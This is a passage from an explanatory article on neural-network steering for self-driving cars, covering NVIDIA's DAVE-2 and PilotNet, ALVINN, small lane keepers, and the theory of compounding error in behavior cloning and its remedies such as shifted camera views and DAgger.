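| Fully connected 2 | all inputs | none | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | all inputs | none | 10 | 510 |
| Output | all inputs | none | 1 | 11 |
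| Total | | | | 252,219 |

The sum agrees with the 250,000 parameters that Bojarski and colleagues report. Counting each weight once for every place the network applies it gives just under 27 million connections, which also matches their figure. The first fully connected layer contains 46 percent of the weights but less than half a percent of the connections.

Each unit in the fifth convolutional layer depends on a 61-by-61-pixel region of the input image, which spans almost the image's full height. The layer's 18 horizontal positions cover overlapping regions, each 8 pixels to the right of the last. The fully connected layers combine them into one steering value. Bojarski and colleagues describe the convolutions as a feature extractor and the later layers as a controller, but add that end-to-end training leaves no sharp boundary between the two.

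People who reuse this design should check its size. Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017), in *DeepPicar*, rebuilt the network for a toy car and found that the open-source version they started from had an extra fully connected layer with about 1.3 million parameters, which made the whole network about six times as large as NVIDIA's. They also reach the count of nine layers differently, leaving out the normalization layer and including the output layer.

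### Why the network predicts 1/r

The same steering wheel angle produces different turns in different cars, since a long car turns in a wider circle than a short one at the same front-wheel angle. NVIDIA collected data with a Lincoln and a Ford and wanted a command that suited both, so it used the inverse of the turning radius, 1/r. The radius r describes the path itself, but it becomes infinite on a straight road and jumps from −2,000 to 2,000 meters when a car changes from a barely perceptible left turn to an equally slight right turn. The inverse passes smoothly through zero, from −0.0005 to 0.0005.

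The loss is the mean squared difference between the network's 1/r and the driver's, or a corrected value in place of the driver's for images that NVIDIA altered to show the car off center. Squaring makes tight bends count for far more than gentle ones. A network that steers straight through a bend with a radius of 20 meters has a squared error of 0.0025, which is 2,500 times the 0.000001 it would have on a highway curve with a radius of one kilometer. Yet an error as small as the one on the highway curve carried the car off center in the earlier highway example, so a low average loss can hide poor highway steering.

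### Seventy-two hours of driving

By March 28, 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. Most of it came from central New Jersey, with some highway data from Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. The roads included tunnels, unpaved roads and residential streets with parked cars, and the conditions included snow, fog, low sun and darkness. The team told drivers only to pay attention and otherwise drive as usual.

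The team labeled the recordings by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, and kept only the lane-keeping parts. It sampled these at ten frames per second, because a higher rate would have added near-duplicates. All 72 hours of recordings would have given 2.6 million frames at that rate, so the selected parts gave fewer, but still thousands of times more than the hundred or so camera images on which Pomerleau trained each ALVINN network. Since most driving is straight, the team also raised the share of frames from curves, which served the same purpose as ALVINN's balanced memory of 200 patterns.

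On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. The car's adaptive cruise control controlled the speed. The team also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without anyone taking over.

Ten miles (16 kilometers) is a short test. The 2020 paper reports that early versions averaged about 10 kilometers between takeovers in the center lane of the same highway. If takeovers came at random at that rate, a car would complete 16 kilometers without one about one time in five. By 1992, ALVINN had already driven more than 32 kilometers in a single run. DAVE-2's advance was that a single network could drive on highways and local roads, with and without lane markings, whereas ALVINN needed a separate network for each kind of road.

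That breadth still depended on what the recordings covered. For a demonstration at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team tuned the car with data it had recorded on the course in unusually rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the organizers changed the fences and banners around the course. The team recorded more data on the spot and retrained the network, and the car then drove well for the rest of the show.

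### From a steering value to a path

The system became known as PilotNet around this time. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) use the name in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* and warn that the system needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention. Over the next three years, the NVIDIA group changed most of the system's parts.

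The most important change in the newer PilotNet is that it predicts a path instead of a steering command. The same steering command can take a car along different paths, depending on how the car handles, how slippery the road is and how much it slopes sideways. Engineers also can't tell from a single steering value where the car is heading, or easily combine that value with the output of an obstacle detector. The newer network's training target is a list of 100 three-dimensional points, one meter apart, and a separate controller steers the car along the predicted path.

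PilotNet produces seven paths at once: one for staying in the lane, four for the first and second halves of lane changes to the left and right, and two for taking the left or right branch where the road splits. An external navigation system picks one. Giving each branch its own output removes much of the ambiguity that makes a network trained on squared error drive straight at a divider. The network also predicts the lane's boundaries, even where the road has no painted lines.

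The training target also changed. At first it was the path the human driver had taken. Networks trained on this target and on artificially shifted images drove poorly on real roads, so the team had people mark the edges of the lane and used the line midway between them. The 2020 PilotNet therefore learned to follow the labeled lane center rather than the driver's path. In simulation it typically deviated from the lane center by about 20 centimeters (root mean square), compared with about 34 for the people who had driven the training cars, though it had not learned this precision from their steering.

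The network became much larger. It used residual blocks, groups of layers that add their input to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Its convolutional layers output 10,240 values, and connecting these to the 256 units of the next layer takes about 2.6 million weights, ten times as many as in all of DAVE-2.

Low image resolution had also limited the system. In the earlier input of 209 by 65 pixels, the full moon would have been two pixels wide. A distant exit ramp was barely visible, and the predicted path sometimes swerved just before one. The team switched to an image of 209 by 113 pixels that sampled the distant part of the road more finely than the near part, because enlarging the whole image fivefold in each direction would have required 25 times as much computation. The change increased computation by 70 percent and the distance between failures in simulation by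 about half.

From 2017 onward, NVIDIA ran a fleet of data-collection cars in the United States, Europe and Japan, choosing routes for variety. Each PilotNet training run used millions of frames and took about two weeks. Human labelers checked one another's work because a few wrong labels could substantially degrade the model's performance. In one case, the predicted path jittered from frame to frame until the team found and removed mislabeled examples.

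By mid-2020, PilotNet could steer an average of about 500 kilometers on highways before a person had to take over, roughly 50 times as far as the early versions. On a trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, the car needed one highway takeover in about 1,300 kilometers. The average excludes highway splits and merges. It reflects improvements to both the controller and the network, and the labels, image format and amount of data also changed, so the published average does not show how much each contributed.

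The system used one front camera, with no laser scanner, radar or map. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* therefore says the result is not directly comparable to most other published figures, and presents PilotNet as one component of a larger driving system.

### How small a lane keeper can be

While PilotNet grew, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) built a lane keeper with a small control part of 19 neurons and 253 connections. The design, described in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, was inspired by the nervous systems of small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. The control part is recurrent, meaning that its neurons carry information from one image to the next. They trained the lane keeper on many hours of human driving around Boston and tested it on a real car.

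A convolutional network first reduces the image to 32 features, which feed the 19 neurons, and the two parts train together. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports 75,000 trainable parameters for the whole system, about as many as DAVE had in 2004. DAVE-2 had about 3.4 times as many. In the press, Yuan (2020) reports that the full network was 63 times smaller than the best convolutional one. If that ratio refers to parameters, the larger network had about 4.7 million. Lechner and colleagues adapted their convolutional baseline from DAVE-2, so it appears to have been a much enlarged version.

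When the researchers added noise to the camera images, their 19-neuron network coped better than the larger ones. An LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, had the best score on recorded data but drove badly with the same noise. LeCun and colleagues had worried in 2005 that a network with access to the past would learn to continue the current turn. This may have contributed to the LSTM's poor driving, but the 19-neuron network also has a memory, so memory alone cannot explain the difference.

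Even the original DAVE-2 network needs little computing power. Bechtel and colleagues ran it on a Raspberry Pi 3, a $35 computer, in DeepPicar, a toy car that cost $70 in total. Going from camera image to steering command took about 23 milliseconds, fast enough for 40 commands per second, compared with 30 in NVIDIA's car. The toy car could steer only hard left, straight or hard right, so they rounded each command to the nearest of the three. The car still stayed on a track from its training data for more than ten minutes, until they stopped the test. *DeepPicarMicro* (2022) describes a similar convolutional steering network on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a much smaller chip of the kind that controls household devices. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) treats DeepPicar as the reference study for running such networks on cheap hardware.

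Together with ALVINN's 3,994 weights, these systems suggest that network size rarely limits lane following on a familiar kind of road. They are weaker evidence that a small network could match PilotNet's 500 kilometers. A toy car on its own training track and a research car in one metropolitan area meet far fewer rare situations than a car on a long highway trip, and none of these small networks has a published distance between takeovers to compare.

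### What today's planners have kept

Like these projects, end-to-end driving systems in 2026 still train a network on recorded driving and let the driving output shape what it extracts from the sensors. They also predict a path rather than a steering value, as later versions of PilotNet did, and some now predict a distribution of possible paths. Guan and colleagues call PilotNet the modern reference point for camera-to-steering learning, but they describe many changes since then. Several cameras, sometimes with laser scanners, have replaced the single front view. Many systems build a map-like view from above or a list of nearby objects inside the network, and take a route command so that they can turn at junctions. Besides human steering, some systems also learn from simulated experts with perfect information, from labels for objects and lanes, or from people's ratings of driving. Newer designs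 add a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, or a language model that takes instructions and helps choose the action. Developers increasingly test these systems in closed-loop simulation as well as on recorded data.

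## Why small steering errors grow

Theorists have calculated how much covariate shift can increase the steering errors of a network trained on recordings. Their results range from almost no increase to exponential growth, depending on what they assume about the driver, the car and the network.

### One error rate, two averages

Write the state of the car and its surroundings as s, the policy as π and the expert as π\*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define d_π as the distribution of states that π produces when it drives for T decisions, averaged over those decisions. Behavior cloning minimizes the loss over the expert's distribution:

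$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The total cost of a drive depends on the policy's own distribution:

$$J(\pi)=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]$$

C_π(s) is the cost, between 0 and 1, of the policy's action in state s, for example 1 whenever the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. Covariate shift is the difference between d_π\* and d_π. The expert's action in each state is the same under both, and only the frequency of the states changes.

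Suppose a network steers wrongly 0.1 percent of the time within half a meter of the lane center and 20 percent of the time farther out. The human driver spent 98 percent of the recording near the center, so the network's error rate on the recorded data is 0.5 percent. When the network drives, it drifts more and spends 30 percent of its time farther out, so its error rate rises to 6.1 percent, about twelve times as high, with the same weights.

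Statisticians use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, including the change from New Jersey roads to a course in Las Vegas, which even a perfect copy of the driver would face. The shift that matters here comes from the policy's own actions and would disappear if the policy copied the driver perfectly.

### How one mistake can spoil a drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost of this shift grows with the square of the drive's length. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. Then:

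$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it is still in the expert's states and its error rate is still ε. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision t is therefore ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the policy is lost from then on and pays a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 decisions that are left, counting the mistake itself. The expected cost is:

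$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2\quad\text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of decisions each mistake can affect. If a mistake did not affect later decisions, it would add only 1 to the total error, which would be about εT.

At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 1,200. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong (ε = 0.0001), the quadratic bound is 144 and the figure without spreading is 0.12. The sum above gives 69, about half the bound, because the first mistake comes halfway through the drive on average. With ε = 0.001, the quadratic bound is 1,440, which is more than the largest possible total of 1,200, since each decision adds at most 1. The bound exceeds the largest possible total whenever ε is greater than 1/T.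 The sum still gives a usable figure of about 502.

The gap widens on longer drives. At ε = 0.0001, doubling the drive from one minute to two quadruples the quadratic bound to 576, while the total without spreading only doubles to 0.24.

Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It trains on correct items but later uses its own predictions. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,200 items, the formula gives about 67 mistakes.

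Ross and colleagues prove that if the expert could take over after any single wrong action and recover at an extra cost of at most u, the policy's extra cost is at most uTε. If a wrong action leads to at most one second out of the lane, u is 20 and the bound for the one-minute drive is 2.4 instead of 144. Here, however, ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, a rate the recordings do not measure. Their DAgger algorithm lowers that rate by asking the expert what to do in states the policy has reached.

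### The quadratic barrier

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a driving-style decision problem in which the total loss of a policy with error rate ε grows quadratically with the number of steps. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning copies the expert perfectly on this problem after a single demonstration. The example shows that a policy with a given error rate can do badly, but not that a learning method has to produce such a policy.

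They proved that with N demonstrations, any method's worst-case extra cost is at least of order |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states. This holds even if the method can query the expert while driving. Behavior cloning reaches the same order when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, so in that setting no method can beat it in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

At each decision, the policy has a chance of about |S|/N of being in a state that no demonstration covered. It has to guess there, and in the worst-case problem it cannot recover from a wrong guess. By decision t, the chance that this has happened is about |S|t/N, and summing over the drive gives a total that grows with the square of the number of decisions.

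The proof allows the states to be unrelated and the expert to follow a different rule at every time step. With 10 states and a constant factor of 1, keeping the extra cost below 1 percent of a one-minute drive would take 1.2 million one-minute demonstrations, or 20,000 hours. NVIDIA recorded about 72 hours for DAVE-2. Driving has much more structure than the proof requires, because real road images resemble one another and a rule for steering through a bend works as well in the second minute as in the first.

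The method also has no information about how actions change the state. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that a method with this information can reduce T² to T^1.5, which is about 35 times smaller for 1,200 decisions. The paper gives the example of a car that has gone off the road, where planning a way back requires knowing how the car will respond.

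### A loss that removes the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more favorable result with a different training loss. The policy gives a probability to each possible action, and the loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the expert's action. A policy that gave the driver's action a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies:

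$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula J is a reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward a drive can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the drive does not appear, so if the reward is a single point for arriving safely, a longer drive needs no more demonstrations. If every decision can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

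The proof uses the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole drive. Both produce the same drive up to the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the policy controls the car. It can therefore be measured from recordings of the expert, with no covariate shift. If the chance is 1 percent, the policy loses at most 1 percent of R. Training with the log loss controls this whole-drive chance directly, whereas the older analysis starts from an error rate per decision and multiplies by T.

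Foster and colleagues trained experts by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, then cloned them from demonstrations of different lengths. With total reward scaled to the same range, the reward gap between clone and expert did not grow with length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

This result assumes that the set of policies includes the expert's, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the policy uses the same weights at every step. If the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations can again grow with T². With separate weights for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the T² growth returns, which is why this result does not conflict with that of Rajaraman and colleagues.

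The formula is mainly useful for showing how the loss scales with the length of the drive, and is not a forecast for a particular network. If each setting of DAVE-2's 252,219 weights, at 32 bits each, counts as a separate policy, log|Π| is about 5.6 million, and keeping the loss below a tenth of R would take roughly 450 million drives. There are finer ways to measure the size of a set of networks.

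### Exponential growth with continuous steering

Steering angles are continuous, so the learner's angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a method can learn a smooth function with an average error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. If every small difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the bounds above, including the one from Foster and colleagues, are useless.

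Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure how far the actions differ from the expert's. They consider systems that seem easy to control, where any disturbance dies away exponentially both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The expert is smooth and always acts the same way in the same state. Even so, they construct problems on which the error while driving after T decisions is at least about 1.05^T times the error on the recordings, up to a fixed cap. That factor is about 2.7 after 20 decisions and 130 after 100. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

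They explain the idea with a simpler system that has a single number x as its state:

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\,\rho\,x_t+u_t$$

Suppose an offset x grows by 5 percent per step without control (ρ = 1.05). It stays on the same side if the sign ξ is +1 and switches sides if ξ is −1, and the learner does not know which. The policy's action u = −1.05x removes the offset in one step in the first case but multiplies it by −2.1 in the second. No single multiple of x shrinks the offset in both cases. Recordings of an expert that keeps x at zero do not reveal the sign. A policy with memory could try one correction, observe the result and then choose. This small system is unstable without control. The system in the main proof is stable without control but needs more dimensions.

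If the system may be unstable without control, the factor rises to 2^T, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid this, whatever kind of policy it produces.

The same paper also shows that if the learned policy itself makes disturbances die away, the error while driving is at most a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, however long the drive. It shows that plain behavior cloning also avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that predicting several actions at once, or adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, can also prevent exponential growth.

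Dividing steering into bins makes exact matches possible again. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that with binned actions and the log loss, the rounding error grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy changes smoothly from state to state. ALVINN's steering units were 0.0034 per meter apart in curvature, so rounding to the nearest one could be off by 0.0017 per meter. Left uncorrected, that error would still put the car a meter off center after about 34 meters. ALVINN avoided this by interpolating between units.

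### Which assumptions fit a car

| Assumption | Who uses it | Steering a car |
|---|---|---|
| The same network acts at every step | Foster and colleagues | True |
| The network can represent the driver's policy exactly | Foster and colleagues | Doubtful, since the driver sees more than one front camera does |
| The driver always does the same thing in the same situation | Foster and colleagues, Simchowitz and colleagues | Roughly true in a lane, false at a fork |
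| A copied action can match the original exactly | Foster and colleagues, Rajaraman and colleagues | False unless steering comes in bins |
| Situations may have nothing in common | Rajaraman and colleagues | False |
| The learner does not know how the system responds | Rajaraman and colleagues, Simchowitz and colleagues | True of plain behavior cloning, though engineers do know |

People also react with a delay, so their actions depend on what they saw a moment ago. In human demonstrations of 90 robot manipulation tasks, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that the person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, not the current one (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*).

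The results for continuous actions are the closest of these to steering, but their worst cases are still far from a car in a lane. The 2^T result is the relevant one because a car with its wheel fixed does not return to the lane by itself. For a drive of 1,200 decisions, the proof of that result requires a state with at least 63 dimensions, whereas a car's place in a lane is largely described by two numbers, its offset from the center and its angle to the road. The direction a car goes when the wheel turns is also known, and Pomerleau built that knowledge into ALVINN's training by adjusting the steering direction for each altered image.

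### Two policies on a straight road

A short calculation shows what decides whether an error grows in a lane. A car travels at 20 meters per second and makes 20 decisions a second, so it moves one meter per decision. Let y be its offset from the lane center in meters and ψ its angle to the road in radians. The policy chooses a curvature κ, and each decision changes the state as follows:

$$\psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+\kappa_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\psi_t,\qquad \kappa_t=-a\,y_t-b\,\psi_t+0.001$$

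The 0.001 is a constant steering error, the same one that put a car a meter off center after 45 meters in the earlier highway example. The numbers a and b set how strongly the policy steers back when the car is off center or at an angle. One policy has a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, and the other is slightly mis-set, with a = −0.0011 and b = 0.1, so it steers very gently away from the center when the car is off to one side. In both cases the car starts in the middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead.

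| Time | Offset with the stabilizing policy | Offset with the mis-set policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.06 m | 0.12 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.09 m | 0.33 m |
| 4 seconds | 0.10 m | 0.94 m |
| 10 seconds | 0.10 m | 5.2 m |

The stabilizing policy settles 10 centimeters off center, which is its constant error of 0.001 divided by a, and stays there while the road is straight. With the mis-set policy, the drift grows by about 1 percent per decision. A typical car in a highway lane has about 0.9 meters to spare on each side, so this drift takes it over the line just before four seconds.

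The quadratic bound is about 1.44 million for both policies, because each disagrees with a perfect driver at nearly every decision and so has ε close to 1. Yet one car never leaves its lane, because its policy shrinks an offset while the other enlarges it. Simchowitz and colleagues require this shrinking for their positive result.

The two policies are hard to tell apart on recordings. With the car 10 centimeters off center and pointing straight ahead, their commands differ by 0.0011 per meter, about a third of the average difference between ALVINN's steering and the human driver's in Pomerleau's test.

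*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzes the same kind of recursion for robot joints and bounds the chance that a joint strays too far from the expert's path. The bound depends on the prediction error multiplied by how much the control loop amplifies it, so a setup with a lower prediction error can have a worse bound if its loop amplifies errors more. Seo assumes random errors that average to zero, so the constant error in the steering example is a harder case.

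### Why behavior cloning often beats the worst case

Human drivers wander a little, which gives the network some examples of steering back. Drivers of NVIDIA's PilotNet training cars were typically about 34 centimeters from the lane center. At that distance, the commands of the two policies above differ by 0.0038 per meter, enough to affect the training loss. If a driver never strayed more than 5 centimeters, the difference would be at most 0.0006 per meter and would probably be lost in ordinary steering noise. The network can therefore learn recovery better from a slightly sloppy driver. Some of the 34 centimeters doesn't help, however, because some drivers prefer one side of the lane.

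*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of coverage to bound the extra cost. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often the expert does. The extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, where ε is measured on the expert's recordings. In the earlier example, the network spent 30 percent of its time far from the center and the driver 2 percent, so C is 15. With u = 20, ε = 0.0001 and 1,200 decisions, the bound is 36 instead of 144. If the driver had never been far from the center, C would be infinite and only the quadratic bound, T²ε, would apply.

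Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, and its error approaches zero with enough data. In the "Goldilocks" regime, which they suspect is common in practice, the network cannot represent the policy exactly, but the demonstrations cover the states it reaches. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the policy and also reaches states the expert never visited. Plain behavior cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks they tested because those were all in the easy regime, so its success there is weak evidence that compounding error is rare.

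More data also helps. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that, across different amounts of training data, compounding error played a significant role only at the smallest, 100 demonstrations. ALVINN and DAVE-2 followed lanes on real roads, but both trained on altered images that showed the vehicle off center, so neither shows that ordinary recordings are enough. The policy of Antonelo and colleagues is better evidence for plain cloning because it matched its expert from plain demonstrations, but it did so only in a simulator and with a map-like image.

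Errors are harder to recover from in other tasks than in lane following. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tracked how action errors grew or shrank in twelve robot manipulation tasks. Few states clearly shrank the error, and many amplified it. Most of the amplification happened in the first few steps, so short measurements can overstate long-run growth.

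A policy can use its view of the lane to correct its steering, but not its speed. Spencer and colleagues describe a car approaching a yellow light, driven by a policy that receives its own previous action as an input. The policy learns to repeat that action, so if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. LeCun and colleagues expected the same problem with successive frames as input. The car can stay centered in its lane the whole time, and nothing in the view of the road prompts the policy to speed up again.

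## Teaching the network to recover from its own errors

Most remedies for covariate shift add examples of steering back from the edge of the lane, which recordings of careful driving lack. Each off-center view needs a correct steering command, which comes either from an engineer's formula or from the expert, who supplies it while the network drives or while a disturbance pushes the vehicle off course.

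The most direct way to teach recovery would be for the driver to swerve on purpose and steer back. Pomerleau considered this for ALVINN but decided against it. The driver would have had to turn training off while swerving, so that the network didn't learn to swerve, and turn it back on while recovering. Covering a full range of positions would have taken many swerves on each type of road, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

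### ALVINN's shifted views

Pomerleau calculated what the camera would have shown from a different position. For each pixel of the new image, the program followed the line of sight from the imaginary camera down to the ground, which it assumed was flat. It then found where that patch of ground appeared in the real image and copied its brightness.

If the imaginary camera is 0.6 meters to the right of the real one, a spot on the road 10 meters ahead moves 3.4 degrees to the left in the image, while a spot 50 meters ahead moves only 0.7 degrees. Turning the camera moves everything by the same angle, so simulating a turn requires no assumption about the ground. Some of the ground the imaginary camera would see lies outside the real image, and filling these gaps left smeared pixels that could mislead the network.

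The flat-ground assumption fails for anything above the road surface. If the camera is 1.5 meters high and a parked car is 10 meters ahead, the line of sight through a point one meter up on the car meets the ground 30 meters ahead. The program therefore shifts that point by 1.1 degrees and the tires by 3.4 degrees, so the car appears to lean.

The new image also needs a new steering direction. Pomerleau computed it with pure pursuit, a steering rule that follows the arc leading to a target point a fixed distance ahead. Let l be that look-ahead distance and d the target's sideways distance from the line along which the vehicle is pointing. The arc starts in the direction the vehicle is pointing, so the center of its circle lies directly to one side of the vehicle, at a distance r. The target lies on the same circle, which means that l² + (r − d)² = r². Solving for the radius gives:

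$$r=\frac{l^{2}+d^{2}}{2d}$$

Suppose the driver is going straight, the look-ahead distance is 25 meters, and the altered image shows the van 0.6 meters to the right of its real position. From there, the driver's target point is 25 meters ahead and 0.6 meters to the left. The turn radius needed to reach it is (625 + 0.36) ÷ 1.2, or about 521 meters, so the label for this image is a gentle left turn with a curvature of 0.0019 per meter. This label moves the hill of activation by about half an output unit in the original ALVINN and by almost three units in the highway version.

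The same method works on a bend. A driver following a curve with a radius of 200 meters is heading for a point 25 meters ahead and 1.57 meters to the side, so d is 1.57 meters. If the altered image puts the van 0.6 meters farther toward the outside of the bend, d becomes 2.17 meters and the new radius is 145 meters. If the shift is toward the inside, d becomes 0.97 meters and the new radius is 323 meters.

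The driver thus chooses the target point, and a formula gives the steering arc that reaches it. Each ALVINN training cycle added 15 patterns, 14 of them with computed labels. An engineer chooses the look-ahead distance, which has a large effect. At 10 meters instead of 25, the same 0.6-meter shift on a straight road gives a turning radius of 84 meters.

These labels teach the network to shrink an offset, which keeps errors from growing. In the earlier model of a car on a straight road, pure pursuit with a 25-meter look-ahead is a policy with a = 0.0032 and b = 0.08. A car that follows this policy from 60 centimeters off center is still 30 centimeters off after 25 meters, because it keeps choosing a new target farther ahead. After 50 meters, it is only about 3 centimeters off. With the constant steering error of 0.001 per meter, it settles 31 centimeters from the center.

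Pomerleau measured how much the altered images helped by comparing three networks.

| Altered images | Stock of 200 patterns | Mean distance from road center | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Drove off the road | Drove off the road |
| Yes | No | 28.9 cm | 62.7 cm |
| Yes | Yes | 2.7 cm | 14.8 cm |

The vehicle left the road without the altered images and stayed on it with them, but it still wandered widely when the network trained only on the latest images. Adding the stock of past patterns cut the standard deviation to about a quarter. Pomerleau's comparison did not include the stock without the altered images, so it does not show how much the stock would have helped by itself.

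### Side cameras and a two-second correction

Bojarski and colleagues used the same approach for DAVE-2, but with better source images. They mounted three cameras behind the windshield of the data-collection car, with the left and right cameras taking real pictures from two off-center positions. For positions in between, and for all rotations, the software transformed the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. Once trained, the network steered using only the center camera.

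The team drew the size of each shift and rotation at random from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it had measured for human drivers. Doubling the 34-centimeter standard deviation typical of the later PilotNet drivers gives 68 centimeters. With that spread, about 14 percent of the altered images would show the car more than a meter off center, compared with about 0.3 percent of ordinary frames. Larger shifts would show the car farther off center but also distort the image more.

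For each altered image, the team replaced the driver's command with one that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. A single pure-pursuit arc cannot correct both. In the ALVINN example, the 521-meter arc reaches the driver's line at an angle of about 2.7 degrees, so the van would still have to straighten out.

Bojarski and colleagues do not give their formula, but two equal arcs in opposite directions would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds. A car 0.6 meters off center at 20 meters per second covers 40 meters in that time, so each arc would have a radius of 667 meters. At 10 meters per second, the radius would be 167 meters, so the same camera image would need four times the curvature. DAVE-2's network has no speed input, so it can adjust for speed only as far as the type of road indicates it.

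As with ALVINN, the expert for these images is partly the driver, whose recordings show where the car should be, and partly the engineers, whose steering model determines how quickly it should return. The network can therefore learn to recover from positions that no driver reached in the recordings, but it also learns any flaws in the steering model.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the network's own driving

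Shifted views rely on an engineer to guess which errors the network will make. In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the network drives and the expert says what it should have done. The algorithm of Ross and colleagues works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the system records the observations and actions.
2. Behavior cloning trains a policy on the recordings.
3. That policy drives, and the expert gives the correct action for every state it reaches.
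4. The system adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The system then keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the driving decisions in place of the policy. The first policies make many mistakes, and without this help they would collect data in places that a better policy would never visit.

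Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds N roughly proportional to the number of decisions T, at least one of the policies has a loss on the states it reaches itself of at most ε_N plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The term ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type could have on the states from all N rounds.

The proof treats the rounds as a repeated game. In each round, the newest policy, which is the best fit to all earlier data, is tested on states that its own actions helped produce. For suitable loss functions, the policies' average loss over the rounds approaches ε_N, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. Substituting ε_N for ε in the earlier recovery bound, uTε, limits that policy's total extra cost to about uTε_N, where u is the maximum extra cost of recovering from one wrong action.

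The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. A policy too simple to fit the expert's answers also has a high ε_N no matter how many rounds it gets. The number of rounds in the theorem is also pessimistic. It would be around 1,200 for a one-minute drive, while the experiments needed far fewer.

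One experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. A person supplied the correct joystick position. A linear policy updated the steering five times per second from the colors of an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, while the kart moved at a fixed speed. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 frames.

Plain behavior cloning did not improve as the human driver recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15, or about 15,000 frames (50 minutes of driving). All three methods used the same number of frames, so the improvement came from where the frames were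 collected.

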